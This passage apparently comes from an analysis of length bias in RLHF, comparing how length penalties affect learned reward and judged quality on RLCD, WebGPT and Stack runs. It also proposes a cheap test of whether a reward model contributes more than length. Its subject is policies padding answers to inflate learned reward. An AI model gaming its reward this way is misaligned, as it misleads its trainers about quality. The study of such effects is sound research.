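A weaker penalty may reduce the reward less than these figures suggest. The penalised RLCD run kept 37% of standard PPO's extra length. If the length-related part of the reward grew in proportion to the tokens added, that run would have kept 54% of the reward gain (the 27% unrelated to length, plus 37% of the remaining 73%). It kept 73%. On the same assumption, the WebGPT run that left out long answers would have kept 22% of the gain, since it kept 21% of the extra length, but it kept 46%. The likely reason is that the first extra tokens raise the learned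 reward more than later ones. If so, a moderate penalty can remove the padding that adds the least reward while lowering the total only modestly.

The estimated share of reward left at equal length poorly predicts whether a penalised run will train at all. Stack had the largest share, but training with the length penalty stalled there. The penalty worked on RLCD, where the share was half as large.

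Lower learned reward also does not necessarily mean lower quality. On RLCD, the penalised run won 44% of prompts against standard PPO and the length-only run won 48%, a gap that chance could explain. The model trained with both a reward model and a penalty thus did no better, in the annotators' view, than the one trained with neither, but its answers were about a quarter shorter, averaging 72 tokens against 98. Nobody compared the two runs directly, and the Stack result shows that comparing runs through a shared opponent can be misleading.

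A developer could cheaply run the missing comparison by training a penalised model, setting T so that a length-only run ends at the same mean length, and having a judge compare the two models' answers to the same prompts. If the penalised model wins clearly, its reward model is contributing more than length. If neither wins, changing α is unlikely to help, and the reward model needs improving first. In Singhal and colleagues' set-up, an extra PPO run took about 32 GPU-hours, and judging 500 prompts cost less than $20.
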